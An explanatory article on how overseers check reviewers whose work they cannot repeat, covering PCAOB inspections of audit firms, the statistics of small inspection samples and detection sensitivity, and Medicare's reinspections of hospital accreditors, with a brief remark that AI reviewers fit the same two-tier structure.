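# Sampling and Process Review in the Oversight of Auditors, Inspectors and AI Reviewers

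## How overseers check reviewers whose work they cannot repeat

Some organisations check people who themselves check others. Financial auditing is a well-documented case. A company draws up its annual accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines them and publishes an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then examines the auditor. Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees the PCAOB.

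A first-tier reviewer checks the original work directly, as the auditor checks the accounts. A second-tier reviewer checks the first-tier reviewer, as the PCAOB checks the auditor. An engagement is one audit of one client by an audit firm. The most relevant clients are issuers, used here to mean companies whose securities fall under the SEC's reporting rules.

The second tier is far smaller than the first, and almost has to be. An audit takes a team of accountants weeks or months and requires access to the client's staff, ledgers and bank records. A body that repeated every audit would need roughly as many accountants as the audit firms have, and somebody would have to pay for every audit twice. Even then, if the two teams disagreed, a third party would have to decide between them, and that party could also be wrong.

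The PCAOB reviews a sample of audit work. In 2024 its staff inspected over 230 firms and reviewed over 900 engagements, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). That averages about four engagements per firm, but the number varies widely. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The 2024 totals seem to include audits of securities brokers and dealers, since the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives 171 firms and over 800 engagements for public companies only. The 2025 totals were slightly lower, at over 200 firms and over 880 engagements, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

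The sampling fraction is the share of first-tier reviews that the second tier examines. It overstates how much of the work is checked twice, because inspectors, such as those at the PCAOB, read only parts of the audits they select. The auditors themselves test only some of the client's transactions.

### A PCAOB inspection, step by step

The U.S. Code's section *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years if it regularly audits 100 or fewer. The PCAOB can adjust these schedules by rule, and it can open a special inspection on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

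Fourteen firms were on the annual cycle in 2024. Six belong to global networks: the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), BDO and Grant Thornton. The other eight are American firms outside those networks. According to the PCAOB staff, the Big Four's clients make up about 80% of the market value of companies listed on exchanges. Although most inspected firms are on the three-year cycle, the annually inspected firms audit companies that make up most of this market value.

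Inspectors begin by choosing which audits to review, without input from the firm. They generally choose the firm's most recently completed audits, though the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures lets them go back to earlier years. Most selections are risk-based, meaning that inspectors pick audits because they look likely to be faulty. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* lists factors that include economic trends, developments in the client's industry, changes in the client's market value, the identity of the audit partner and past inspection results. Inspectors pick others at random. At the annually inspected firms, roughly three quarters of the selections from 2022 to 2024 were risk-based and between 16% and 21% were random. A specialist "target team" chose the rest to study emerging topics, such as audits of biotech startups.

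The PCAOB says it picks some audits at random to keep its selections unpredictable. A firm that worked out the risk criteria might take special care over the clients that met them and less over the others, but random selection makes this risky because any of the other audits could be inspected. Random picks also give a fairer picture of the firm's ordinary work than risk-based picks, which inspectors choose because they look likely to have problems. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that, because of this risk-based selection, results may not represent a firm's audits overall. The warning is right, although the Center represents the audit profession and has an interest in a mild reading of the results.

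Within each engagement, the inspectors then choose focus areas, the parts of the audit they will examine. They favour areas that are complex, that are more likely to contain a serious misstatement, or where they have found faults before. They often choose revenue. They also choose some "non-traditional" areas, often simpler and more routine ones they have seldom examined, and vary these from year to year to see how auditors handle work they don't expect to be inspected.

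For each focus area, the inspectors read the work papers, which record the tests the auditor ran, the evidence it gathered and the conclusions it drew. They also interview the people who did the work. File review means reading the first-tier reviewer's records of selected engagements and questioning those responsible. Most of it takes place within seven months of the audit report, by which time the auditor must have assembled a final file. The Board has been shortening the deadline for assembling that file from 45 days after the report to 14, partly so that inspectors can start sooner and partly to leave less time for anyone to alter the file improperly.

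An inspector who suspects a fault raises it with the firm first, and may ask for further documents. If the inspector still suspects a fault, the inspection team sends a written comment form, to which the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in its report. The firm can respond again when it sees the draft. Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB must consider the firm's response and attach it, without confidential material, to the final report. A firm that still disagrees has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.

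The comment procedure protects firms against mistaken accusations, because a firm will soon tell an inspector who has overlooked a document. It does not catch bad work that an inspector has read and passed, since the firm has no reason to object and nobody else has seen the file. Most of the faults in a published report are therefore probably real, but the procedure doesn't show how many others the inspectors missed.

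The public report sorts the remaining findings by seriousness. Part I.A covers engagements in which the Board believes the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules, and Part I.C covers possible breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The deficiency rate is the share of examined engagements in which the second tier reports a serious fault, which for the PCAOB usually means a Part I.A finding. PCAOB staff put the rate at 39% for all inspected firms in 2024. Inspectors can refer a matter to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the SEC, but a finding in a report is not itself a ruling that anyone broke the law.

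### The separate review of quality control

Inspectors examine the audit firm as well as its files. A firm's quality control system is meant to ensure that its audits meet the standards. It covers whom the firm hires and promotes, which clients it accepts, how it supervises its teams, and how it catches its own mistakes. Process review means examining this system rather than the audits it is meant to produce. US law requires the PCAOB to inspect both audit files and quality control systems, and regulators in other countries do the same. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members about both activities. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes one such survey, to which members from 52 jurisdictions contributed.

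The PCAOB's inspectors tailor this part to each firm. They may interview the firm's leaders and read management reports to see whether the leaders put audit quality ahead of other business aims. They may read a sample of partners' personnel files to learn whether pay and promotion reward careful auditing or winning clients. They may check how the firm weighed the risks of accepting the client in particular engagements, and whether the audit responded to those risks. Where foreign affiliates did part of the work, the inspectors may check how closely the American team supervised it. They may also examine the firm's internal inspection programme, in which the firm reviews a selection of its own audits.

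Inspectors also consider how serious the faults in individual engagements are, how often they recur and what might have caused them, then judge whether they point to a defect in the firm's quality control system. One team can do a poor audit in a well-run firm, so faults do not always indicate such a defect. The PCAOB warns readers not to conclude from any number of Part I findings that it has also criticised the firm's quality control.

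For 2026, inspectors have used a standard called QC 20 as their benchmark. The SEC has approved the final amendments to its replacement, QC 1000, which takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB (2026) and outside advisers have also been discussing a redesign of inspections that would draw more on quality control.

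Criticisms of the system go into Part II of the report, which is not public at first. Under the U.S. Code, they stay confidential permanently if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the Board can publish them. Congress gave no reason in the text of the law, but it probably wanted the threat of publication to give firms a motive and a deadline to fix the problems. On March 26, 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released further portions of an earlier report because the firm had not resolved certain quality-control issues in time.

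Under this arrangement, investors and others outside the firm can read about faults in particular audits within months, but they learn about faults in the system behind those audits only if the firm fails to fix them. When no criticism of a firm's system has been published, they cannot tell whether the system was sound all along or was poor until the firm fixed it in the eleventh month.

### Two limits that the PCAOB declares

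The first limit is that, according to the PCAOB, readers should not take its reports "to provide any assurance" that a firm's audits, or its clients' accounts, are free of faults the reports do not describe. The PCAOB adds that it does not design inspections to identify every deficiency, even in the audits it reviews.

A faulty piece of audit work can stay out of an inspection report in three ways. The inspectors may not have picked the engagement, they may have picked it but read about revenue when the fault was in inventory, or they may have read the right pages and not noticed the fault. The probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty item notices the fault is the reviewer's sensitivity, and the inspection procedure does not measure it. A larger sample makes it more likely that inspectors pick the faulty engagement, but it does not make them more likely to notice a fault in the pages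 they read.

The second limit is that inspectors have no direct access to the client's managers, books or underlying records. They see what the auditor kept and what the client has disclosed publicly. If an auditor recorded inspecting a warehouse, the inspector can judge whether the note is adequate and question the person who wrote it, but cannot go and count the stock. A Part I.A finding therefore means that the auditor lacked grounds for its opinion, and usually does not establish whether the accounts were wrong. The more important problem for oversight is that a persuasive file can support a false opinion.

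People use the reports for more than these limits allow. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) treats changes in the results as "one of the few objective measures" of how audit firms perform. The PCAOB says a report is not a balanced report card or an overall rating tool, but its staff, in the update on 2024, call inspection results an important marker for audit quality and compare them across firms and years. Both the caution and the comparisons are understandable, since the results are a poor basis for ranking firms but there is little other evidence.

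### Four ways to check a reviewer

The PCAOB mainly uses file review and process review. Overseers can also use two other methods, and each of the four provides a different kind of knowledge and has different drawbacks.

Reviewing a file takes expert time, though much less than the original work took. The PCAOB's finances allow a crude estimate of the cost. According to Accounting Today, the PCAOB's net operating revenue was $376.1 million in 2025, staff made up 76% of operating expenses, and more than half of the staff costs went on registration and inspections. If spending was close to revenue, that is more than $140 million, or about $160,000 for each engagement reviewed. This figure is rough because it includes the reviews of quality control and leaves out overheads such as offices and computing. An overseer who reads the file can judge whether the record supports the conclusion, and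 so can identify reviews that were badly done, or at least badly documented, but can infer little about work that left no trace in the file. A reviewer who knows that inspectors will read the file may also put effort into it that should have gone into the work.

A process review covers a lot of work with little effort. Inspectors who examine how a firm pays its partners learn something relevant to every audit those partners sign, including the great majority that no inspector will ever open. But this assumes that good arrangements produce good reviews, and a firm can have an excellent manual that its staff ignore. Inspectors partly guard against this by following particular engagements through the firm's procedures. Even so, a favourable process review shows only that the firm has the means to do good work.

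Re-performance means independently repeating the first-tier reviewer's work and comparing the results. It is the most expensive method, since each repetition costs about as much as the original and the second team needs the same access to the client. It also gives the most direct evidence of what the first-tier reviewer missed. This evidence is imperfect, because both teams can miss the same fault, and their results may differ because the client's circumstances changed between reviews. A planted-error test avoids some of these difficulties. The tester inserts a fault without telling the reviewer and checks whether the reviewer finds it. The tester knows the right answer, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

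PCAOB inspectors cannot re-perform an audit because they lack access to the client, but they can check the firm's own reviewers in a similar way. Their procedures allow them to compare their findings on an audit with those of the firm's internal inspectors on the same audit. If the internal inspectors passed work that the PCAOB then faults, the firm's monitoring is less sensitive than it appeared. The comparison takes little work because both sets of inspectors need only the audit file, but it cannot reveal problems that the file does not show.

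In direct observation, an overseer watches first-tier reviewers at work and scores how they do it. The observer has to be present for as long as the work takes, which makes the method expensive and hard to schedule. PCAOB inspectors select completed audits, so they cannot watch the work being done. An observer can see things that reviewers leave out of their files or tidy up, such as a question nobody asked or a storeroom nobody entered. But people probably take more care when someone is watching, so a good score may reflect a reviewer's best work rather than their usual work. A reviewer can also follow every step correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, which the observer will notice only if they know the right one.

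The same structure appears beyond company accounts. Private accreditors inspect American hospitals, and government survey teams reinspect some of them to see what the accreditors missed. Accountants audit pension and other workplace benefit plans, and the US Department of Labor reviews a sample of those audits. An AI reviewer, which judges, grades or monitors another AI system's work, is also a first-tier reviewer, and the people who check some of its judgments are the second tier.

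Assessing the second tier in each of these settings requires evidence on three questions. The first is how many bad reviews it catches, and how many it misses, among those it examines. The second is how the prospect of a check changes first-tier reviewers' behaviour. Even a small sample could do a great deal of good if it made them more careful with everything, or harm if it made them careful only about what inspectors look at. The third is how far the results from a few hundred examined engagements, most of them chosen because they looked risky, support a conclusion about the thousands that nobody examined.

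## What a sample can show: the statistics of checking a few cases

An overseer who examines 64 audits out of 1,000 may want to find particular bad audits so that somebody can correct them, or to estimate how common bad audits are so that investors and regulators know how far to trust the other 936. A small sample works fairly well for estimating how common bad audits are, but badly for finding particular ones. People who ask after a scandal why inspectors missed that audit are therefore often being unfair.

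The numbers in the example are realistic. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) says a firm performs hundreds and sometimes thousands of audits a year. Suppose for now that inspectors draw the 64 at random and recognise every bad audit they examine. Real inspectors don't fully meet either assumption, but the simple case shows the best a sample of this size can do.

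### The chance of drawing a bad audit

If one of the 1,000 audits is disastrous, the chance that it is among the 64 sampled is 6.4%, the same as the fraction of audits sampled. To have a 95% chance of including it, inspectors would have to examine 950 audits, so sampling would save them little work.

The odds improve when there are several bad audits and inspectors need to hit only one. Statisticians call this discovery sampling. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, applies it to contaminated buildings. Someone divides the surfaces of a room into equal squares, swabs a random selection, and asks how likely the swabs are to hit contamination if, say, 1% of the squares have it. The same formula works for audits. If N is the number of audits, D the number of bad ones and n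 the number examined, then

P(at least one bad audit in the sample) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no bad audit. This is the hypergeometric formula, which allows for the fact that inspectors never draw the same audit twice.

If ten of the 1,000 audits are bad, the formula gives a 48.5% chance of finding at least one of them, so inspectors would be slightly more likely than not to see only good audits. To raise the chance of finding a bad one to 95%, they would need a sample of 258. If fifty audits were bad, a sample of 57 would be enough.

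Clients dislike sample sizes like 258. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report on checking inventories, describes clients who object when auditors ask for about 300 items out of 1,000, because of the cost or because the number seems excessive. Auditors can shrink the sample by tolerating more bad items or accepting less confidence. The report proposes using what they already know about the inventory. A favourable process review might provide similar knowledge about an audit firm, but the smaller sample would then depend on good procedures leading to good audits, which a larger sample would have tested.

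When the population is much larger than the sample, removing one audit hardly changes the odds for the next, so we can use the simpler binomial formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of audits that are bad. For ten bad audits in 1,000, it gives 47.4%, which is close enough to the exact 48.5% for most purposes.

### What a clean sample rules out

Now suppose that inspectors examine the 64 audits and find nothing wrong. Bad audits may still exist, but they can't be very common, or the sample would probably have contained one. To put a limit on the rate, set the probability of a clean sample at 5% and solve for p:

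(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of n cases contains no adverse events, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is approximately 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this approximation, now widely known as the rule of three, when they read of operations with a complication rate of zero. It recommended the rule for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 64 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of 4.6%. If the true rate were any higher, a record like that would occur less than one time in twenty.

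The probability that the rate is under 4.6% depends partly on how likely a bad firm seemed before anyone checked any cases, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%.

Auditors apply the same reasoning to their clients. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, an auditor might test whether staff followed a control, such as getting approval for each payment, and might tolerate lapses in up to 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no lapses, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is then about 3/60, or 5%. If the sample contains two lapses, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. This caution is justified because a population with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer lapses in about 42% of such samples.

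A clean sample of 64 audits, 6.4% of the total, is therefore compatible with as many as 44 bad audits among the 1,000, on the exact formula. But it practically rules out a firm that does one audit in ten badly, because such a firm would produce a clean sample only about one time in a thousand.

When the sample does contain bad audits, the usual measure of precision is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). If 13 of the 64 are bad, the estimated rate is 20% and the standard error is 5 percentage points, which puts the true rate between about 10% and 30%. That is precise enough to tell a good firm from a terrible one, but not to rank firms with similar rates. Telling similar rates apart takes a much larger sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on checking batches of manufactured parts, gives an example in which the plan should pass about 95% of batches with 5% faulty parts and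 reject about four in five of the worse batches. For batches of 500 parts, a sample of 51 is enough if the worse batches have 15% faulty parts, but the sample has to be 226 if they have 8%.

### Why the number examined matters more than the fraction

Suppose the firm does 10,000 audits instead of 1,000, and inspectors still examine 64. The sampling fraction falls from 6.4% to 0.64%, and so does the chance of drawing the one disastrous audit. But the exact upper bound on the fault rate from a clean sample rises only from 4.4% to just under 4.6%. Each random draw provides about as much information about the fault rate among many audits as among few. The total number of audits noticeably affects the bound only when the sample includes a large share of them.

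According to the PCAOB's sampling standard, the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small. In a cattle example from Stevenson's *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021), a vet needs to test 545 animals from a population of a million to estimate an infection rate of around 15% to within 3 percentage points. For a population of 1,000, the same formula gives a sample of 353, which is only about a third smaller even though the population is a thousand times smaller.

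An overseer who wants estimates should therefore ask how many reviews it can examine for each group it wants to describe. With 640 inspections spread evenly over ten similar firms, it could estimate a 20% deficiency rate to within about 3 percentage points for all ten together, but only to within about 10 points for each firm. Estimates for the smallest firms are much less precise. If inspectors examine four engagements, the PCAOB's rough average, at a firm that does many more audits than that, and all four are clean, the upper bound on the firm's rate of bad audits is 53%.

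### When inspectors overlook faults

All of these figures assume that inspectors notice every fault in the files they examine. Veterinary epidemiologists have had to drop the equivalent assumption, because tests for cattle diseases miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, survey the methods by which a country can support a claim to be free of a disease. The basic formula multiplies the infection rate by the test's sensitivity, Se:

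P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − p × Se)^n

If inspectors notice only half of the bad audits they examine, the chance of catching the one disastrous audit falls from 6.4% to 3.2%. On the binomial approximation, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad audits falls from 47% to 27%. The upper bound on the rate of bad audits after a clean sample doubles, from 4.6% to 9.1%, because inspectors who miss half of the bad audits are as likely to find none when the rate is 9.1% as inspectors who miss nothing are when it is 4.6%.

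This formula allows for missed infections but not for false alarms. Meletis and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because vets follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or refuted it. The PCAOB's comment procedure serves a similar purpose, so the errors in its published results are probably mostly missed faults. If inspectors report faults in 20% of a random sample and their sensitivity is 50%, the true rate is about 40%.

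A larger sample does not help with any of this. Auditors call the problem nonsampling risk. The PCAOB's standard gives the example of an auditor who writes to every customer on a company's books to confirm what each one owes, but who may still learn nothing about debts the company never recorded. According to the wording in force until December 15, 2026, good planning, supervision and firm management can reduce this risk to a negligible level. That seems optimistic as a general rule. An auditor who confirms every recorded debt has no sampling risk but may still be badly wrong, and the results would not reveal the error.

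### How little a second tier corrects directly

The same multiplication shows how much the second tier can achieve by finding and correcting errors itself. Start with 100 errors in the original work. A first-tier reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 20. The second tier examines 5% of the work, which on average contains one of the 20, and notices half of what the first tier missed. On average, then, it removes half an error and leaves 19.5. As a share of all the original errors, the direct correction is

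(1 − 0.80) × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005

or 0.5 of the remaining 20 percentage points. Doubling the sample would raise this to 1 point. Examining all the work would raise it to 10, at twenty times the cost. A third tier that sampled 5% of the second tier's reviews, and also noticed half of what was left, would add about a hundredth of a point.

Choosing risky cases helps, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the second tier's selections contain three times as many errors as average, it removes 1.5 points instead of 0.5. Direct correction can still be valuable when a single error is very harmful and inspectors happen to find it. But it does little to reduce the number of errors, so most of the second tier's value has to come from something other than direct correction.

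First-tier reviewers might work more carefully if they know someone may check them. If the prospect of a check raises their sensitivity from 80% to 82%, their miss rate falls by 2 percentage points, four times the reduction from direct correction. Experiments would be needed to show whether it has any such effect.

People can also act on what the sample reveals about the work nobody examined. Suppose a quarter of the remaining errors come from one badly designed checklist. Inspectors who notice the pattern in a few files can get the firm to replace the checklist, which lowers the error rate in future work by up to 5 percentage points.

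Manufacturers do this systematically through acceptance sampling, in which inspectors examine part of a batch to decide what to do with the whole. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the purpose is to make that decision, not to estimate the batch's quality. In one scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors examine 50 items from each batch of 2,000. If they find two or fewer faulty items, they replace those and pass the batch. Otherwise, they examine all 2,000 and replace every faulty item.

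When 5% of the incoming items are faulty, replacing only the faulty ones in the sample would bring the rate down to just under 4.9%. The full scheme brings it down to about 2.6%, because 46% of the batches fail and inspectors then check every item in them. They end up examining an average of nearly 950 items per batch instead of 50, and the sample's results lead to the larger reduction only because of this extra work.

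An audit inspectorate could not respond to a bad sample by repeating all of a firm's audits, but the firm could recheck one procedure across many engagements after inspectors found it faulty in a few. An overseer can also inspect more when quality is poor and less when it is good. According to NIST, Harold Dodge, who helped to popularise acceptance sampling, described a system in 1942 that did this to encourage manufacturers to control their own processes.

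### Random and risk-based selection

Inspectors can use a random sample to estimate a firm's rate of bad audits, but they can find more bad audits by choosing ones that look risky. Suppose that 200 of the firm's 1,000 audits look risky and that 24 of these (12%) are bad, compared with 16 of the other 800 (2%), for an overall rate of 4%. On average, a random sample of 64 contains between two and three bad audits, while a sample of 64 from the risky group contains between seven and eight. However, about 12% of the audits in the risky sample are bad, three times the firm's true rate, and the inspectors learn nothing about the other 800 audits.

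Inspectors can sample risky audits more heavily and still estimate the firm's overall rate if they know each audit's chance of selection. Suppose they draw 24 audits at random from the risky group and 40 from the rest. Each risky audit in the sample then represents about eight, and each of the others represents 20. To estimate the overall rate, inspectors calculate the rate in each group and weight it by the group's size, which gives 0.2 × the risky rate + 0.8 × the other rate. This is called stratified sampling, and the weights correct the distortion that the extra risky audits would otherwise cause. The table compares four ways to allocate the same 64 inspections.

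| Selection of the 64 audits | Bad audits drawn, on average | Standard error of the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random from the 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 points |
| All from the risky group | 7.7 | No valid estimate |
| 48 risky, 16 others | 6.1 | 2.9 points |
| 24 risky, 40 others | 3.7 | 2.1 points |

The split of 24 and 40 finds more bad audits than the simple random sample and gives a more precise estimate. The split of 48 and 16 finds even more bad audits, but its estimate is less precise because one more bad audit among the 16 raises the estimated overall rate by 5 percentage points. Stevenson explains that stratifying makes an estimate more precise when the groups differ a lot from one another and the items within each group are similar. Inspectors therefore gain nothing from stratifying if their risk criteria pick out audits that are no worse than the others.

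Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should examine every item for which they judge that no sampling risk is acceptable, for instance because one misstatement could exceed the tolerable total, and sample only the rest. An overseer could do the same by inspecting the audits of a few very large banks every year. This is the best available answer to the 6.4% problem, but it works only when someone can guess in advance where a disaster might occur.

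PCAOB inspectors pick most audits by judgment, so their selections are not a stratified sample of this kind. Nobody knows what chance a given audit had of being picked, so the results cannot be weighted. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* does break down the deficiency rate by selection method, so readers can at least look at the random picks separately.

At the PCAOB's recent rates of random selection, a firm with 64 inspections has only 10 to 13 audits picked at random. If 12 random picks are all clean, the upper bound on the firm's deficiency rate is 22%. Pooling firms gives a larger sample. According to the Center for Audit Quality, 22% of the 366 selections at the annually inspected firms in 2019 were random, or about 80 audits. That is enough for a rough estimate for those firms as a group, provided the analyst gives larger firms their proper weight.

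Changing the mix of risk-based and random selection can also change the headline deficiency rate, even when the audits stay the same. In the example above, a sample that is 80% risk-based and 20% random would show a deficiency rate of about 10.4%. If the random share rose to 40%, the rate would drop to 8.8%. The PCAOB's random share rose from 15% in 2018 to 22% in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* puts the share at nearly 40% in 2021 and 2022, though PCAOB staff give about half that for 2022.

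Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 28% in the 2024 inspections to 5% in 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of such an improvement arising by chance at 1 in 6,000. The calculation appears to treat both years' audits as random draws, but most were not selected randomly, so the exact odds mean little. Still, a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sample can't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors chose easier cases, or the PCAOB noticed or reported fewer of the faults that were there. The last explanation could account for the whole drop only if the share of faults that reached the report fell by about four fifths.

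### Clustered faults and shared blind spots

A sample of 64 audits may contain fewer than 64 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose inspectors choose eight of a firm's offices and draw eight audits from each. Audits from one office probably resemble one another, since the same managers supervise them and the same people train the staff. After seeing seven good audits there, an inspector learns less from the eighth than from an audit somewhere else. Stevenson gives the standard correction, the design effect:

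D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items drawn from each cluster, and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which runs from 0 (items in a cluster are no more alike than any others) to 1 (they are all the same). The effective sample size is the sample size divided by D. With b = 8 and ρ = 0.2, D is 2.4, so the 64 audits are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. The upper bound from a clean sample rises from under 5% to about 11%.

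In one of Stevenson's examples, donors who gave out cooking stoves want to know how many households still use them. With 75 households in each village and a correlation of 0.2, the donors have to visit 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to get an estimate as precise as one from about 456 independent households. For non-communicable diseases the correlation is typically between 0 and 0.05, and values above 0.4 are uncommon. Audit offices may be more or less uniform than herds and villages, so anyone who applies the correction to audits should try a range of values.

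Drawing the 64 at random from all 1,000 audits avoids this problem for estimates about those 1,000, no matter how the faults cluster. The problem returns when people use the results to predict next year's work. If eight office managers largely determine the quality of every audit, replacing one manager can change more than a hundred audits at once.

Shared faults are at least easy to sample. If a defective template spoils 300 of the 1,000 audits, even ten random picks have a 97% chance of including one of them. But the inspectors also have to recognise the defect, and correlation can do much more damage at this step than the design effect suggests.

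The earlier calculation with 50% sensitivity assumed that inspectors had an independent 50% chance of missing each bad file. Suppose instead that they always notice some kinds of fault and never notice others, and that each group accounts for half of the bad audits. Their average sensitivity is still 50%. A clean sample of 64 then sets the usual bound of 4.6% on the share of audits with faults they notice. It sets no bound on the share with the other faults, because the sample would look clean whether those faults affected 1% of the audits or all of them.

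The calculation across tiers has the same weakness. The PCAOB's standard includes a model that multiplies the risks of successive checks missing a misstatement, treating those risks as independent. If a client's controls would miss 50% of misstatements and the auditor's analytical procedures would miss 30%, only 15% should get past both. But the errors that survive a first check are probably harder than average to spot, and a second reviewer with similar training may well miss them for the same reason. In the example with 100 errors, the second tier's 50% has to be its sensitivity to the 20 errors that the first tier missed. If the second tier would notice half of all errors but only a tenth of those 20, its direct correction falls from 0.5 points to 0.1.

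## Repeating the work on a sample: studies that measure what reviewers miss

Few overseers have the resources for re-performance, in which a second team repeats the first-tier reviewer's work. But American health regulators have done it for decades in hospitals and nursing homes, and the results cast doubt on the first reviews.

### Medicare's second inspections of hospitals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays only facilities that meet its health and safety conditions. State inspectors can check a hospital for this, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor to do it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme, has approved nine accreditors, which inspect more than 9,000 facilities a year, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). The accreditor is the first-tier reviewer, and it has a reason to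 be lenient because an unhappy hospital can take its fees to another accreditor.

Until March 2020, CMS checked the accreditors by having state inspectors repeat a sample of their inspections. Within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, the state team did its own full inspection without seeing the accreditor's findings. For each serious deficiency the state team cited, meaning that the facility had failed an entire Medicare condition, CMS checked whether the accreditor had cited anything comparable. The accreditor got credit even if it had rated the problem as less serious.

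CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers fiscal 2019, the last full year of results. State teams reinspected 99 hospitals. That was about 7% of accreditors' hospital inspections that year, but only 3% of all accredited hospitals, because accreditation lasts up to three years. The state teams found serious deficiencies in 48 of the 99 hospitals. In 42 of those 48, the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency.

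CMS reports this as a "disparity rate" of 42%, which is 42 divided by all 99 hospitals. But the accreditor could not have missed a serious deficiency in the 51 hospitals where the state found none. Among the 48 where it could have, it missed something in 88%. The official rate is the product of two numbers, the share of hospitals with serious deficiencies and the share of those where the accreditor missed one:

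48/99 × 42/48 = 0.485 × 0.875 = 0.424

An accreditor can therefore get a low disparity rate by inspecting carefully or by having clients with few problems. The table shows how much this matters. Its last column is the number of misses divided by the number of facilities with serious deficiencies.

| Facility type, fiscal 2019 | Reinspected | With serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | Official disparity rate | Miss rate among facilities with serious deficiencies |
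|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| All | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 87% |

Accreditors of hospitals and accreditors of home health agencies both missed at least one serious deficiency in 88% of the facilities that had any, although the home health accreditors look five times better on the official measure. CMS says the official rate is lower for home health agencies because they treat patients at home, so inspectors have no buildings to find fault with.

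CMS also used to score accreditors on their paperwork, such as whether they reported their inspection schedules accurately and included the required information in letters to facilities. From 2017 to 2019, average scores on the measures it later retired ranged from 85% to 99%. CMS eventually recognised that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

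### How far to trust the 88%

Accreditors may catch far more than 12% of serious deficiencies, because the 88% miss rate is per hospital, not per deficiency. CMS applies what it calls an all-or-nothing rule. If the state team cites three serious deficiencies and the accreditor cited only two of them, the whole inspection counts as a miss. Suppose every faulty hospital has three serious deficiencies and the accreditor has an independent 50% chance of catching each. It will then miss at least one in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of these hospitals, which matches the rate in the data.

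CMS's data on building safety suggest that the miss rate per fault is indeed much lower. In fiscal 2019 and 2020, state teams cited categories of building-safety fault 960 times across 139 hospital inspections. They cited sprinklers 165 times, and the accreditors had missed 53 of these, or 32%. CMS gives the figure as 5.5% because it divides the 53 by all 960. Across all building-safety categories, CMS's figures imply that accreditors missed a little over a third.

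The 60-day gap is another problem because CMS assumes that a deficiency the state team found was already there when the accreditor visited. That assumption is reasonable for a hole in a fire barrier, but less so for infection control, which staff may have tightened for the accreditor and relaxed afterwards.

Repairs during the gap also bias the comparison. Suppose 100 hospitals each have one serious deficiency and the accreditor catches 60 of them. If half of those 60 hospitals fix the problem before the state team arrives, the state will find 30 deficiencies that the accreditor caught and 40 that it missed. The miss rate will appear to be 57% when it was 40%. CMS doesn't correct for this, and the size of the effect depends on how quickly hospitals fix problems.

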